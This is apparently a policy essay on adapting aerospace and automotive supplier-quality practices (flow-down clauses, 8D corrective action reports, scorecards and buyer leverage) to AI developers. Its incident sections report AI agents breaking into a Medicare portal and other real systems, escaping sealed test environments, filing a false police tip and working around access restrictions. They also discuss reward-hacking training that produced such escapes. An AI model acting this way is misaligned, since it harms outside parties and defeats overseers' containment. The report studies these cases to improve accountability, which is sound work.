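The federal guidance that Schoemaker hoped to strengthen has changed since President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. Schoemaker's recommendations still seem sensible, particularly the one on training, because a purchasing officer who can't understand an audit report can't make much use of it.

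Schoemaker expects third-party audits of AI to be manageable because the auditor would assess a single product and not the whole company's practices. Such an audit would be cheaper, but it would leave out internal deployment.

Compliance costs look like less of an obstacle in AI than in defence. CMMC had to reach tens of thousands of companies, many of them small, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers. A bill of $594,000 can keep a small machine shop out of defence work, but it would be negligible for Anthropic or OpenAI. The difficulty with AI is getting the developer to accept the clause at all.

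### Whose terms

The Pentagon writes the contract its suppliers sign, whereas most AI customers sign the developer's contract, or one from an intermediary that has signed the developer's. Big customers negotiate changes, starting from the published terms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS) revise their terms often. The versions they published in 2025 took broadly similar positions.

Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS offered few warranties in their customer terms. Anthropic and AWS provided their services "as is", and Anthropic left customers to judge whether an output suited their purpose. OpenAI promised that its service would materially match its documentation, but disclaimed most other warranties. None of the three promised anything in these terms about how a developer tests or contains its models.

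All three generally capped their liability at about what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months, with some exceptions. Under caps like these, less can be recovered at each step up the supply chain, so the developer pays the least for a fault in its model, even though it is best placed to prevent it. For example, an insurer might pay a software vendor $200,000 a year for a claims assistant, and the vendor might spend $20,000 of that on the model. If a fault in the model costs the insurer $5 million, the insurer can recover at most $200,000 from the vendor, and the vendor can recover at most $20,000 from the developer.

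Customers did have a kind of audit right covering the handling of personal data, because EU data protection law requires any company that processes such data on another's behalf to grant one. Providers usually respond to audit requests by sending a report such as a SOC 2. AWS customers agreed to exercise the right by having AWS commission its usual outside audits.

Meanwhile, the developers imposed detailed rules on their customers. Anthropic's usage policy listed insurance claims among its high-risk uses. When a decision directly affected a consumer, a qualified professional had to review it first, and the consumer had to be told that AI was involved. OpenAI prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in insurance and several other fields without human review. Both companies restricted customers from using their models to build competing ones. A vendor that used Claude through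 Amazon's Bedrock platform accepted both Anthropic's and Amazon's terms, and had to make sure that its own users followed the rules.

AI does have flow-down requirements, but the supplier imposes them on the buyer. Some of them protect outsiders, and a careless insurer may well need a rule about human review more than the developer does. But the customer gets little in return, since it may have to explain how it uses the model without having a matching right to ask how the developer made it.

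Copyright is an encouraging exception. In 2023 many companies worried that a model's output might get them sued. Microsoft promised to defend its customers against such claims, and OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises within about four months. Customers' concern and competition among suppliers changed the standard terms without any flow-down clause, although in that case the risk fell on the customers themselves.

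### What European law adds

The EU AI Act gives some of these buyers rights they could not easily negotiate, most usefully in Articles 25 and 53.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that want to build those models into their own AI systems. This includes the tasks a model suits, its size and architecture, how to integrate it, and where its training data came from. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice also agreed to answer reasonable requests for more information, normally within 14 days. The article has applied to new models since August 2025, and models put on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

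This right would help vendors like the GovAI Coalition's, who said they could not answer questions about a model they had not made. But the right belongs to the vendor, not to the insurer that buys from it, and the required information doesn't cover how the developer contains unreleased models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but they report to regulators, and customers have no right to see those reports.

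Article 25 of the EU AI Act resembles a flow-down clause. A company that sells a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with whoever supplies the model or other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the company needs to meet its legal duties. The supplier can still protect its trade secrets. A company that puts its name on somebody else's high-risk system, or substantially changes it, takes over the original provider's legal duties for that system.

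The article was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to delay it until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It also will not cover many buyers. The high-risk list includes pricing life and health insurance, but probably not an assistant that only helps to process claims. The vendor can demand only what it needs to comply with the Act, which again concerns the system on sale.

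Public bodies in Europe can also use the EU's model clauses for buying AI, which a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. One version is for high-risk systems and a lighter one is for others. The clauses require the supplier to manage risks, document the system, keep logs and cooperate with an audit by the public body or someone it appoints. They are voluntary and don't cover commercial matters such as payment and liability. A city could copy them into its contract with a vendor, but the vendor would still have to persuade the developer to accept matching terms.

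### A clause for a developer's safety controls

Suppose an insurer wanted to try anyway. A clause on containment, modelled on the Pentagon's, might read:

> The Developer shall not run any model, released or unreleased, in a sealed test environment until someone outside the testing team has confirmed that the environment has no route to the internet. If a model gains unauthorised access to anyone else's systems, the Developer shall inform the Customer within 72 hours of discovering it. An independent auditor shall check compliance with both duties every year, and the Customer shall receive the auditor's conclusions. Each party shall include this clause, unaltered, in its contract with the next party in the supply chain towards the Developer. The Developer shall also include this clause in its contracts with companies that run tests for the Developer.

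The clause has to pass from the insurer to the software vendor, then to the cloud platform, the developer and finally the testing company. Some of these four handovers are much more likely to succeed than others.

The first handover is feasible, since a vendor that wants the insurer's business may well sign. But the vendor would be promising something it cannot deliver, because it probably accepted the platform's terms by ticking a box and has nobody there to negotiate with. If this second handover has a 10% chance of success and the others stay at 90%, the clause reaches the testing company only about 7% of the time. A vendor that fails to pass the clause on is in breach of contract, but the liability cap keeps the damages low.

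The cloud platform could do more because it negotiates directly with developers, who need its computers and customers. It is unlikely to reopen those contracts for one insurer, but it could require the same commitment from every developer whose model it sells. This requirement would be harder to apply to open-weight models, which the platform can often offer without any contract with the developer. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, which gives it influence but also a reason not to publicize Anthropic's failures.

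The developer is the party best able to carry out the clause. Checking a test environment for a route to the internet takes little effort, and an auditor can confirm that somebody did it. The reporting duty needs more care, because the 72 hours start only when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that never searches its records would still comply. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four security incidents, so the auditor should also examine how the developer searches for incidents. A notice to thousands of customers would soon be public, so the developer might as well publish it.

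Ordinary flow-down should work at the last handover, from the developer to the testing company, because the developer is the customer and can choose another company. It also matters a good deal there, since an outside partner built the tests in which Claude reached the open internet.

The insurer could avoid the weak second handover by asking the vendor for something the vendor controls. The contract could require the vendor to use only models whose developers have published these commitments and the auditor's latest conclusions, and to tell the insurer within five days of learning that a developer has withdrawn them. B&B handles plating this way, requiring the machine shop to choose from a list of firms that someone else has approved. The vendor can keep this promise without negotiating with anyone, as long as at least one developer with a good enough model has published the commitments.

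## Changes, corrective action and removal

A customer approves a part as the supplier makes it at the time. Buying a new machine, moving to another town or switching to a cheaper plating shop can later make that approval worthless. Manufacturers therefore have rules for what a supplier must do when it changes something and what happens when a part turns out to be defective.

Like B&B Airparts, GKN Aerospace wants to approve changes to its suppliers' processes and locations. Suppliers must also give three months' notice before starting production in a new plant, and report a change of ownership or a serious breach of their computer systems within three business days.

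Under change control, a machine shop may put off a harmless improvement to avoid the paperwork. Aerospace buyers mostly accept this drawback because they prefer a process they have already checked to a slightly better one they haven't.

### A bolt that snaps

When a defect reaches the buyer, the buyer can send a corrective action request, a formal demand that the supplier contain the defect, find and fix its cause, and prove that the fix works. GKN Aerospace gives suppliers two business days to contain a problem, five to submit an analysis of the cause, and fifteen to answer a formal request. It can also require them to use the eight disciplines (8D), a problem-solving method that Ford popularised in the late 1980s.

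Suppose a mechanic finds that a landing-gear bolt has snapped the morning after it was tightened. The plating shop that coated it might respond like this:

- **D0, emergency response.** The shop stops shipping bolts and warns the customer.
- **D1, team.** It brings together the line supervisor, an oven technician, an inspector and a metallurgist.
- **D2, description.** The metallurgist sees the kind of fracture that hydrogen causes. The bolt came from a lot of 400.
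- **D3, containment.** The team traces the whole lot. The shop still has 150 bolts, the customer has 210 in stock and mechanics have fitted the other 40, which they now replace.
- **D4, root cause.** An oven had failed, so the lot waited eleven hours for baking instead of the permitted four. The team also has to explain why nobody caught this. The inspection form asked whether the bolts had been baked, but not when.
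- **D5, choice of fix.** The line will start a lot only when an oven is free, and the shop's software will refuse to release any lot that was baked late.
- **D6, fix and proof.** The shop makes both changes and shows that they work.
- **D7, prevention.** It changes the form on its other plating lines and updates its control plan.
- **D8, closure.** The customer accepts the report, and the shop's managers thank the team.

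Proving that the fix worked is hard because the fault was rare. Suppose one lot in 50 used to go into the oven late. If the fix had done nothing, the chance that the next n lots would all be on time is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 149. At ten lots a week, that takes about 15 weeks, but the reply is due in three. The shop can instead enter a false baking time and see whether the software refuses to release the lot. This test takes a few minutes, and it is convincing because the team knows how the fault arose.

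### Scorecards and escalation

Buyers also keep score between defects. GKN Aerospace can combine a supplier's ratings into one figure, with 50% of the weight on quality, 30% on delivery and 20% on corrective action. A supplier with ratings of 99.5%, 90% and 60% would get

0.5 × 99.5 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 88.75

Its parts are nearly perfect, but poor corrective action and late deliveries pull the score down.

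GKN Aerospace may also charge a supplier up to $1,000 for each defect it records, on top of costs such as rework and transport. The $1,000 maximum rises by $100 a year. The charge can apply even when the supplier reported the defect itself and asked permission to ship the part. This seems unwise given the research on suppliers that hide problems, although a supplier caught hiding a defect would presumably lose much more.

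A supplier that keeps failing faces heavier measures. Car companies typically escalate in this order:

1. The supplier inspects every part before shipping it, on top of its normal checks.
2. An outside firm inspects every part again, at the supplier's expense.
3. The buyer freezes new business. The supplier keeps its current contracts but can't win others.
4. The buyer moves the work elsewhere and removes the supplier from its approved list.

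GKN Aerospace can also report a supplier that stops responding to OASIS, the aerospace industry's shared supplier database.

An AI customer could copy some of these measures. An insurer might have clerks check every letter a model drafts, and ask the developer for a discount to cover the clerks' time. The freeze looks more useful, because developers release new models every few months and the insurer could refuse the next one without disrupting work that depends on the current one. It is unclear how much the developer would mind.

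### Same name, different model

Customers that connect their own software to a model can often pin a dated version, which keeps the weights the same. People who use ChatGPT or a similar app have less control. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and withdrew the update within days.

Even a pinned version of a model can behave differently when the systems around it change. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse, although the weights had not changed. In mid-2026, Anthropic made a deliberate change when it restored its Claude Fable 5 model after an interruption. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reports that requests to Fable 5 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would now fall back to another model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic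 announced the change, but a customer could no longer rely on its earlier coding tests to judge what it was buying.

Developers also retire model versions. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a public model, and Amazon generally promised six months for models on its Bedrock platform. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but let business customers keep it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model from ChatGPT consumer app* (2026). Customers could still access the model from their own software.

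Carmakers often make suppliers keep producing spare parts for ten years or more after a car goes out of production. A bank that needs three months to approve an AI model can't properly replace one on 60 days' notice. It has to be testing a successor most of the time, or rush the approval once it gets the notice.

AI customers also lack an agreed rule for which changes void earlier evidence. They could start with something like this:

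| Change | Evidence in doubt | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, or a fallback to another model | Nearly all tests of the model | Approve it again |
| New standing instructions or filters | Tests of refusals and harmful output | Repeat those tests |
| New servers or serving software | Reliability and consistency | Run a short comparison with saved answers |
| New rules on keeping customer data | Privacy and security review | Review the terms, without testing the model |
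| Weaker containment or monitoring inside the developer | Audit of the developer's safety controls | Ask the auditor to look again |

Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A bank's lawyers might object to this requirement more than to new model weights.

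It would be sensible for customers to let developers tighten safeguards and report the change afterwards, but to require notice and time for testing before developers loosen any. Customers should not want a veto over every change, because a developer that learns attackers can get past a filter should strengthen the filter the same day, without waiting for thousands of customers to approve.

### When an audit finding lapses

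The same problem affects audits, which is why Brundage and colleagues want a finding to lapse automatically when one of its assumptions fails.

Suppose an auditor concludes that a commercial model gives little help to someone trying to make a known chemical weapon. That finding might depend on a particular version of the weights, a working classifier that blocks dangerous answers, and a rule that no customer can turn the classifier off. If the developer exempts a group of customers from the classifier, the finding no longer covers them until the auditor has reviewed the exemption.

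To catch such changes between reviews, Brundage and colleagues would add automated monitoring of the model's behaviour and the system's configuration.

A rough calculation shows why a fixed expiry date is a poor substitute. Suppose a finding rests on six assumptions, each with an independent 3% chance of failing in any month. The chance that all six still hold after t months is

0.97^(6t)

This is about 58% after three months and 11% after a year. The 3% is an invented figure, but even a small monthly risk adds up quickly when there are many assumptions.

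The proposal works only if somebody notices the failure. Anthropic took eleven months to find the gap in one of its classifiers, and a finding that relied on that classifier would have stayed in force throughout. Each assumption therefore needs its own alarm or regular test. Some have an obvious trigger. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low mainly because they weren't capable enough, so that conclusion should lapse as soon as Anthropic has a much stronger model, even an unreleased one.

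### The Medicare portal and the murder tip

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how far developers are from giving prompt notice of defects.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The team reported finding no evidence that the agent had seen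 patient records.

OpenAI thus took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Under the Pentagon's rule of 72 hours from discovery, the email would have been nearly four weeks late. GKN Aerospace is stricter, giving suppliers one business day to report after realising that a bad part *may* have reached the customer.

The government was responsible for some of the delay. Staff at Services Australia first saw OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, nevertheless complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

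In the second incident, Anthropic had set its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates this to 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

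Anthropic disclosed this case and several others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some, Claude had used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required payment. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

Neither victim was a customer returning a faulty product. The police and Services Australia had not ordered anything, and both learned what had happened from the developer. Corrective action in manufacturing usually starts when a customer finds a bad part, but here every customer's scorecard could have shown a perfect quarter. Detection depended on the developers searching their own records, which means they also have to keep them. (GKN Aerospace's suppliers keep records on critical safety items for 40 years.)

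Outsiders also have no contract that names someone to call. A supplier knows its customer's quality manager, but OpenAI wrote to a public inbox. Developers could partly fix this by agreeing on points of contact with national cybersecurity agencies in advance.

Customers could still include such incidents on their scorecards by recording how long the developer takes to find an incident and how long it then takes to tell those affected. They should be much stricter about delays in telling those affected than about delays in finding the incident. If they penalize slow discovery too heavily, a developer that never searches its old records will look better than one that does.

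### A developer's corrective action report

Developers already write something like an 8D report when their service fails. OpenAI has to explain outages because customers notice them. Its explanation of an outage on 25 July listed the affected products, gave times to the minute and identified the root cause, an incompatible configuration update (OpenAI, 2026).

The closest equivalent for harm to outsiders is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which followed its disclosure that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It covers much of what the plating shop would have to cover:

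- **Containment.** Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. But it had not traced the whole lot at first. The incident that Anthropic missed in its first search dated from January.
- **Root cause.** Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It also suspected that the models had explained away signs that the internet was real, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.
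- **Why nobody caught it.** For most high-risk tests, Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, after the event.
- **Fix.** A new classifier blocks attempts to escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.
- **Proof.** A search of recent internal tests found no case in which a model had broken out of Anthropic's own sandbox, although models had made use of various misconfigurations.

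Anthropic also tried to reproduce the fault, as a good 8D team would. It trained a model on 80 real training environments in which the model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved as much. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence that it caused the actual incidents, and Anthropic suggests only a partial connection.

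A buyer would probably send the report back and ask for better proof that the corrective actions work. The plating shop can test its software lock in minutes, whereas Anthropic set no figure that would show its models had become less reckless. Its response to the Philadelphia tip was vaguer, a change in training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior". The state of the science explains some of this, but Anthropic could still have given each containment measure a date and a test to pass.

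The bigger difference is that the plating shop can't close the case until its customer accepts the report, whereas Anthropic decided for itself when to resume testing, although it was also planning an independent review with METR. Before adopting the next model, a large customer could reasonably ask for METR's confirmation that the new classifier and checks are running.

### When the customer loses the model

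Corrective action can also hurt customers, because the quickest way to contain a dangerous model is to switch it off.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified a recall. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working. Fable 5 had gone on general release only that week, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

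The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Some American organisations had regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, while cloud platforms were to get Fable 5 back "as quickly as possible", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Most customers were without the models for about 19 days. Online services commonly promise 99.9% availability, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. Customers that could switch to an older Claude model lost much less, but no contractual notice period would have helped the others.

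There is no sign that OpenAI's safety pause in August interrupted anyone's service. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but that work on customer products continued. Some people could not sign in to ChatGPT for about half an hour on 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced the pause, but OpenAI (2026) traced this to mismatched settings in its sign-in system.

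A pause in training may delay the next model, but it leaves the current one running. Customers therefore have little reason to oppose such pauses and more reason to worry about withdrawals of models they already use. They can guard against a withdrawal by keeping a second developer's model approved and ready. However, they would have to repeat the approval work for every important version, and the second model may not help if both run on the same cloud platform or one government order covers both.

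Customers should also be careful with penalties for lost service, because a developer that owes compensation for every hour a model is offline has a reason to leave a dangerous one running. A contract could waive the penalty when the developer withdraws a model for safety reasons, as long as it explains why and refunds the unused service.

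## Whether the threat to stop buying is credible

A buyer's ability to enforce the deadlines in its supplier manual depends on whether it can buy elsewhere. A small machine shop might have to close if GKN Aerospace stopped ordering from it, whereas losing one bank as a Claude customer would barely affect Anthropic. How far AI customers can insist on audits or incident notices therefore depends on how much they spend and how easily they can leave.

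### What a refusal costs

A developer should accept a requirement when the profit it expects to lose by refusing is at least as large as the cost of complying:

Σ sᵢ·pᵢ·m·R ≥ C

R is the developer's yearly revenue, sᵢ is the share of it that comes from buyer i, and pᵢ is the chance that this buyer leaves if the developer refuses its demand. The margin, m, is what the developer loses on each dollar of lost sales after subtracting the costs it avoids. The sum covers every buyer that makes the demand, and C is the cost of meeting it.

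Take a developer with $50 billion in revenue and a margin of 0.5. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) A customer that spends $100 million a year has a share of 0.2%. If there is a 20% chance that it will leave, refusing puts at stake

0.002 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $50 billion = $10 million a year

Ten million dollars would pay for a thorough outside audit. METR's largest assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees over eleven weeks. But the threat of losing $10 million would not persuade the developer to hold back a new model if the delay cost $1 billion. To persuade it, buyers who account for 20% of its revenue would have to make the same threat.

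The answer changes a lot with p:

| Requirement, with an invented cost | Share of revenue needed if p = 0.2 | Share needed if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit, $10 million | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Second team to repeat some of the tests, $50 million | 1% | 4% |
| Release delay, $1 billion | 20% | 80% |

The $100 million customer puts the same $10 million at stake whether the developer sells $50 billion a year or $500 billion, because the amount depends only on what the customer spends. But a larger developer loses more from each week a release is delayed. As developers grow, a customer with a fixed budget therefore keeps its power to get an audit but loses whatever power it had over release dates.

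The condition leaves out customers that a developer might win by complying. It also doesn't account for the fact that a lost customer may stay away for years, which would raise the stake.

It also takes p as given, though p is the number customers are most likely to bluff about. A buyer will leave only if it values what it asked for more than the cost of switching, and the developer can make a reasonable guess at both. Suppose switching would cost a bank $2 million. The bank would probably pay that to stop its clients' files from leaking, but it is much less likely to pay it for better containment of an unreleased model, because that mostly protects other people.

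### Axles and chips

Carmakers have a kind of power over their suppliers that AI customers lack. In the early 2020s, General Motors accounted for roughly 40% of the sales of American Axle, which makes axles and drive shafts. A similar supplier with $6 billion in sales and a 20% margin would earn $480 million a year from its main customer. A 5% chance of losing that customer would mean an expected loss of $24 million a year, enough to pay for a good deal of auditing and paperwork.

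The supplier also can't easily replace the lost orders, because a line built for one pickup truck's axles is of little use to anyone else. Carmakers often own the dies and moulds in their suppliers' factories and can move them to another supplier. They award new contracts for each generation of a car, so they can punish a supplier without stopping current production.

Manufacturers depend on their suppliers too, especially where they have followed Deming's advice to buy each part from only one. In February 1997 a fire destroyed the Aisin Seiki factory that made almost all of Toyota's brake proportioning valves, and Toyota had to stop most of its Japanese assembly lines for several days. A carmaker that relies on a single supplier can credibly threaten to withhold the next contract, but not to stop buying immediately.

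Supplier manuals allow for this. Like B&B Airparts, the aircraft parts maker Sonaca North America provides for an exception to its minimum requirements. Its *Supplier Quality Requirements Manual* (2026) lets it approve a supplier that falls short of them "based on business needs", unless this conflicts with its customer's requirements. The clause is sensible because a buyer sometimes needs a part that only one firm makes, but that firm can infer from it that the minimum is negotiable.

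The chip shortage of 2021 showed how little power the same carmakers had over a supplier with bigger customers. When the pandemic closed showrooms in spring 2020, carmakers cut their chip orders, and chipmakers sold the capacity to companies making phones, laptops and games consoles. Car sales recovered faster than expected, and the carmakers had to wait for chips. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, earned only about 3% of its 2020 revenue from car chips and nearly half from smartphones. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage reduced car production by 7.7 million vehicles in 2021.

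In the condition, s was small and m was close to zero. A chipmaker with other customers waiting loses almost nothing when one stops buying.

Supplier qualification made the carmakers' position worse. Chips for cars have to pass stress tests, some lasting 1,000 hours, and the company that makes the brake controller or engine computer then has to approve the chip in its own product. A carmaker therefore couldn't replace a missing chip with a similar one within a few weeks. Strict approval gives a buyer more information about its suppliers but makes them harder to replace.

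Some carmakers responded by offering chipmakers more in return. In 2023, for example, General Motors signed a long-term agreement with GlobalFoundries to reserve production capacity for GM's suppliers.

The US defence department lost its power over chipmakers more slowly. In 1962 the government bought practically every integrated circuit that American firms produced, and it could set their specifications as it liked. Its share fell to about 37% by 1968 and to a few per cent by the early 1990s, mainly because the civilian market grew, first for computers and then for consumer electronics.

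In June 1994 the US defence secretary, William Perry, told the armed services to rely on commercial and performance standards wherever they could, and required officials to get a waiver before imposing a military specification. During the 1990s Motorola, Intel and other companies stopped making military versions of their chips, and the department's engineers increasingly had to test commercial parts themselves. An enterprise customer that buys a standard AI model today starts from roughly the same position, with a commercial product that it has to test for itself.

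### When suppliers answer

Getting information from suppliers is easier than getting them to change what they do. In *Engaging Supply Chains in Climate Change*, Jira and Toffel (2013) studied suppliers whose customers had asked them about greenhouse gas emissions and climate risks through a shared questionnaire. Suppliers were more likely to answer when more of their customers asked and when those customers seemed committed to using the answers. They were also more likely to answer if they were in a more profitable industry or in a country that regulated greenhouse gases. The same factors influenced how complete the answers were.

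These results fit the condition fairly well. Each additional request adds a term to the sum, and a customer that seems likely to use the answer has a higher p. The profitability result suggests that suppliers also need spare money to comply, which the condition does not include. However, filling in a questionnaire takes little effort, and an answer doesn't show that the supplier emitted any less. The study is also observational, so other differences between suppliers could explain part of the pattern.

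A bank that asks an AI developer for an audit report should use the same wording as other banks and say which purchase depends on the answer.

### Anthropic's customers

The best public figures on who buys AI models come from the prospectus (S-1) that Anthropic filed in October 2026 and amended the next month. In 2025, two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). In 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, and the five largest together provided about 25%.

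Most customers are far smaller. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), about 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million in the twelve months to the end of September, more than 1,900 brought in over $1 million, and more than 11,900 brought in at least $100,000. With the same p and m as before, a $1 million customer puts $100,000 a year at stake, which might pay for one auditor for part of a year.

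Growth makes the loss of any one customer harder to notice. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, about twelve times its revenue a year earlier and $5.4 billion more than in the second quarter. At that pace of growth, Anthropic would replace the revenue from a customer that spends $100 million a year ($25 million a quarter) in about ten hours. The customers it already had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much as they did then.

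This pace is unlikely to last. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed steeply in percentage terms, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

The five largest customers are in a different position from the rest. If they still provide 25% of revenue, together they spend about $17 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. At a margin of 0.5, a 20% chance of losing them all means an expected loss of $1.7 billion, which is more than the hypothetical cost of the release delay.

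It is doubtful that Anthropic's largest customers would threaten to stop buying over safety. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors have guessed that the two largest in 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which both sell coding tools. If so, they could leave fairly easily, because both products already let users choose among several developers' models. But a company that sells coding tools mostly wants a model that writes good code at a low price.

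### The cloud platforms

Cloud platforms have less leverage than their share of Anthropic's sales suggests. Amazon and Google handled 47% of those sales in 2025, and cloud partners handled 48% in 2026. But if a platform stopped offering Claude, many of its customers could buy directly from Anthropic or through another platform, and the platform would lose its cut of their spending.

The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through cloud partners overstates what Anthropic earns from those sales. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts everything a customer pays through a cloud partner as revenue and records the partner's cut as a sales and marketing cost. Other things being equal, its margin is therefore lower on cloud sales than on direct sales. OpenAI counts only its own cut of sales through Microsoft's platform, so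 the two companies' revenue figures are not directly comparable.

Anthropic also buys from the platforms. By October, it had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft for computing, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). A platform that pushed Anthropic hard would be threatening one of its own largest customers. But Anthropic can't run its models without these companies' data centres, so a platform that cared about containment could still influence Anthropic, though more as a supplier of computing than as a buyer of models.

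### Boom and slump

How much profit a developer loses when a customer leaves depends on what it can do with the freed capacity. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year commitments. If a large customer had left, Anthropic could have given the capacity to other customers or its own researchers, or eventually rented less at the high price. It would have lost some profit, but much less than the customer's spending suggests. TSMC was in a similar position in 2021.

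The same departure would hurt Anthropic much more in a slump. Its commitments for computing and infrastructure now total roughly $895 billion, and it owes much of this whether or not anyone uses its models. Its customers have made few such commitments. Kahn reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers that pay according to use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. If demand fell and left the data centres half empty, profit would fall by almost as much as sales.

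Anthropic is trying to reduce the risk of customers leaving by offering lower rates to enterprise customers that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. A customer that signs one gives up most of its power to leave, so it should ask for audit results and incident notices before signing, while the developer is still trying to win its business. Once it is in a contract it can't cancel, it can only threaten not to renew.

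### Leaving for another model

Switching from one leading developer to another is easier than switching foundries, because nobody has to build new tooling. The customer still has to adjust its instructions to the new model, connect its software, repeat its tests and have its lawyers read another contract. Suppose a bank that spends $100 million a year on a developer's model uses it for 40 tasks, and moving each task takes two people three weeks. At $4,000 per person per week, the move costs about $1 million, or 1% of the bank's annual spending on the model.

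For large customers, a difference in quality may matter more. If the bank gets $300 million worth of work a year from its model and the next-best one does 5% less, switching costs it another $15 million every year. The leading models are close enough that the gap could be smaller for many tasks, and the rival may be better at some. But the bank's programmers may strongly prefer the model they use and object if a purchasing manager threatens to take it away. A rival short of computing power may also be unable to take on so much work at once.

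A customer can threaten to send a fifth of its requests to a rival instead of leaving completely. This would cost the developer $10 million a year, the same as the expected loss from a 20% chance of losing the whole account. The threat is more credible than one to leave because the customer can carry it out without shutting anything down.

Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones but are good enough for a lot of routine work. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that running them takes more technical expertise and that they may lack the most advanced abilities in areas such as coding and financial analysis. Rob Gregory, head of information security at the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini that a company that switches to them is "trading control for responsibility".

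A bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers usually pays the developer nothing and has no contract with it. The bank's s is zero, so it can't ask for an audit of how the developer contains the next model. Although the bank may know more about where its data goes, it may know less about how its supplier behaves. A bank that switches to open weights to punish a careless closed developer therefore hurts that developer's sales but may end up with no developer it can audit. If it rents the open model from a cloud platform, it can audit only how the platform hosts the model.

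### What buyers have said

In April 2025, the chief information security officer of JPMorganChase, the largest bank in the United States, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). Opet asked software companies to treat security as at least as important as new products, make default settings secure, be more open about risks, and provide continuous evidence that controls work instead of yearly compliance checks. The letter was about online software in general and mentioned AI only in passing, but an AI customer could ask for much the same.

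Opet recommended rejecting insecure ways of connecting outside software to a company's systems until suppliers offered something better, but also conceded that companies have "little choice but to rely heavily" on a few leading providers. A supplier reading both statements would probably think its customers quite unlikely to stop buying.

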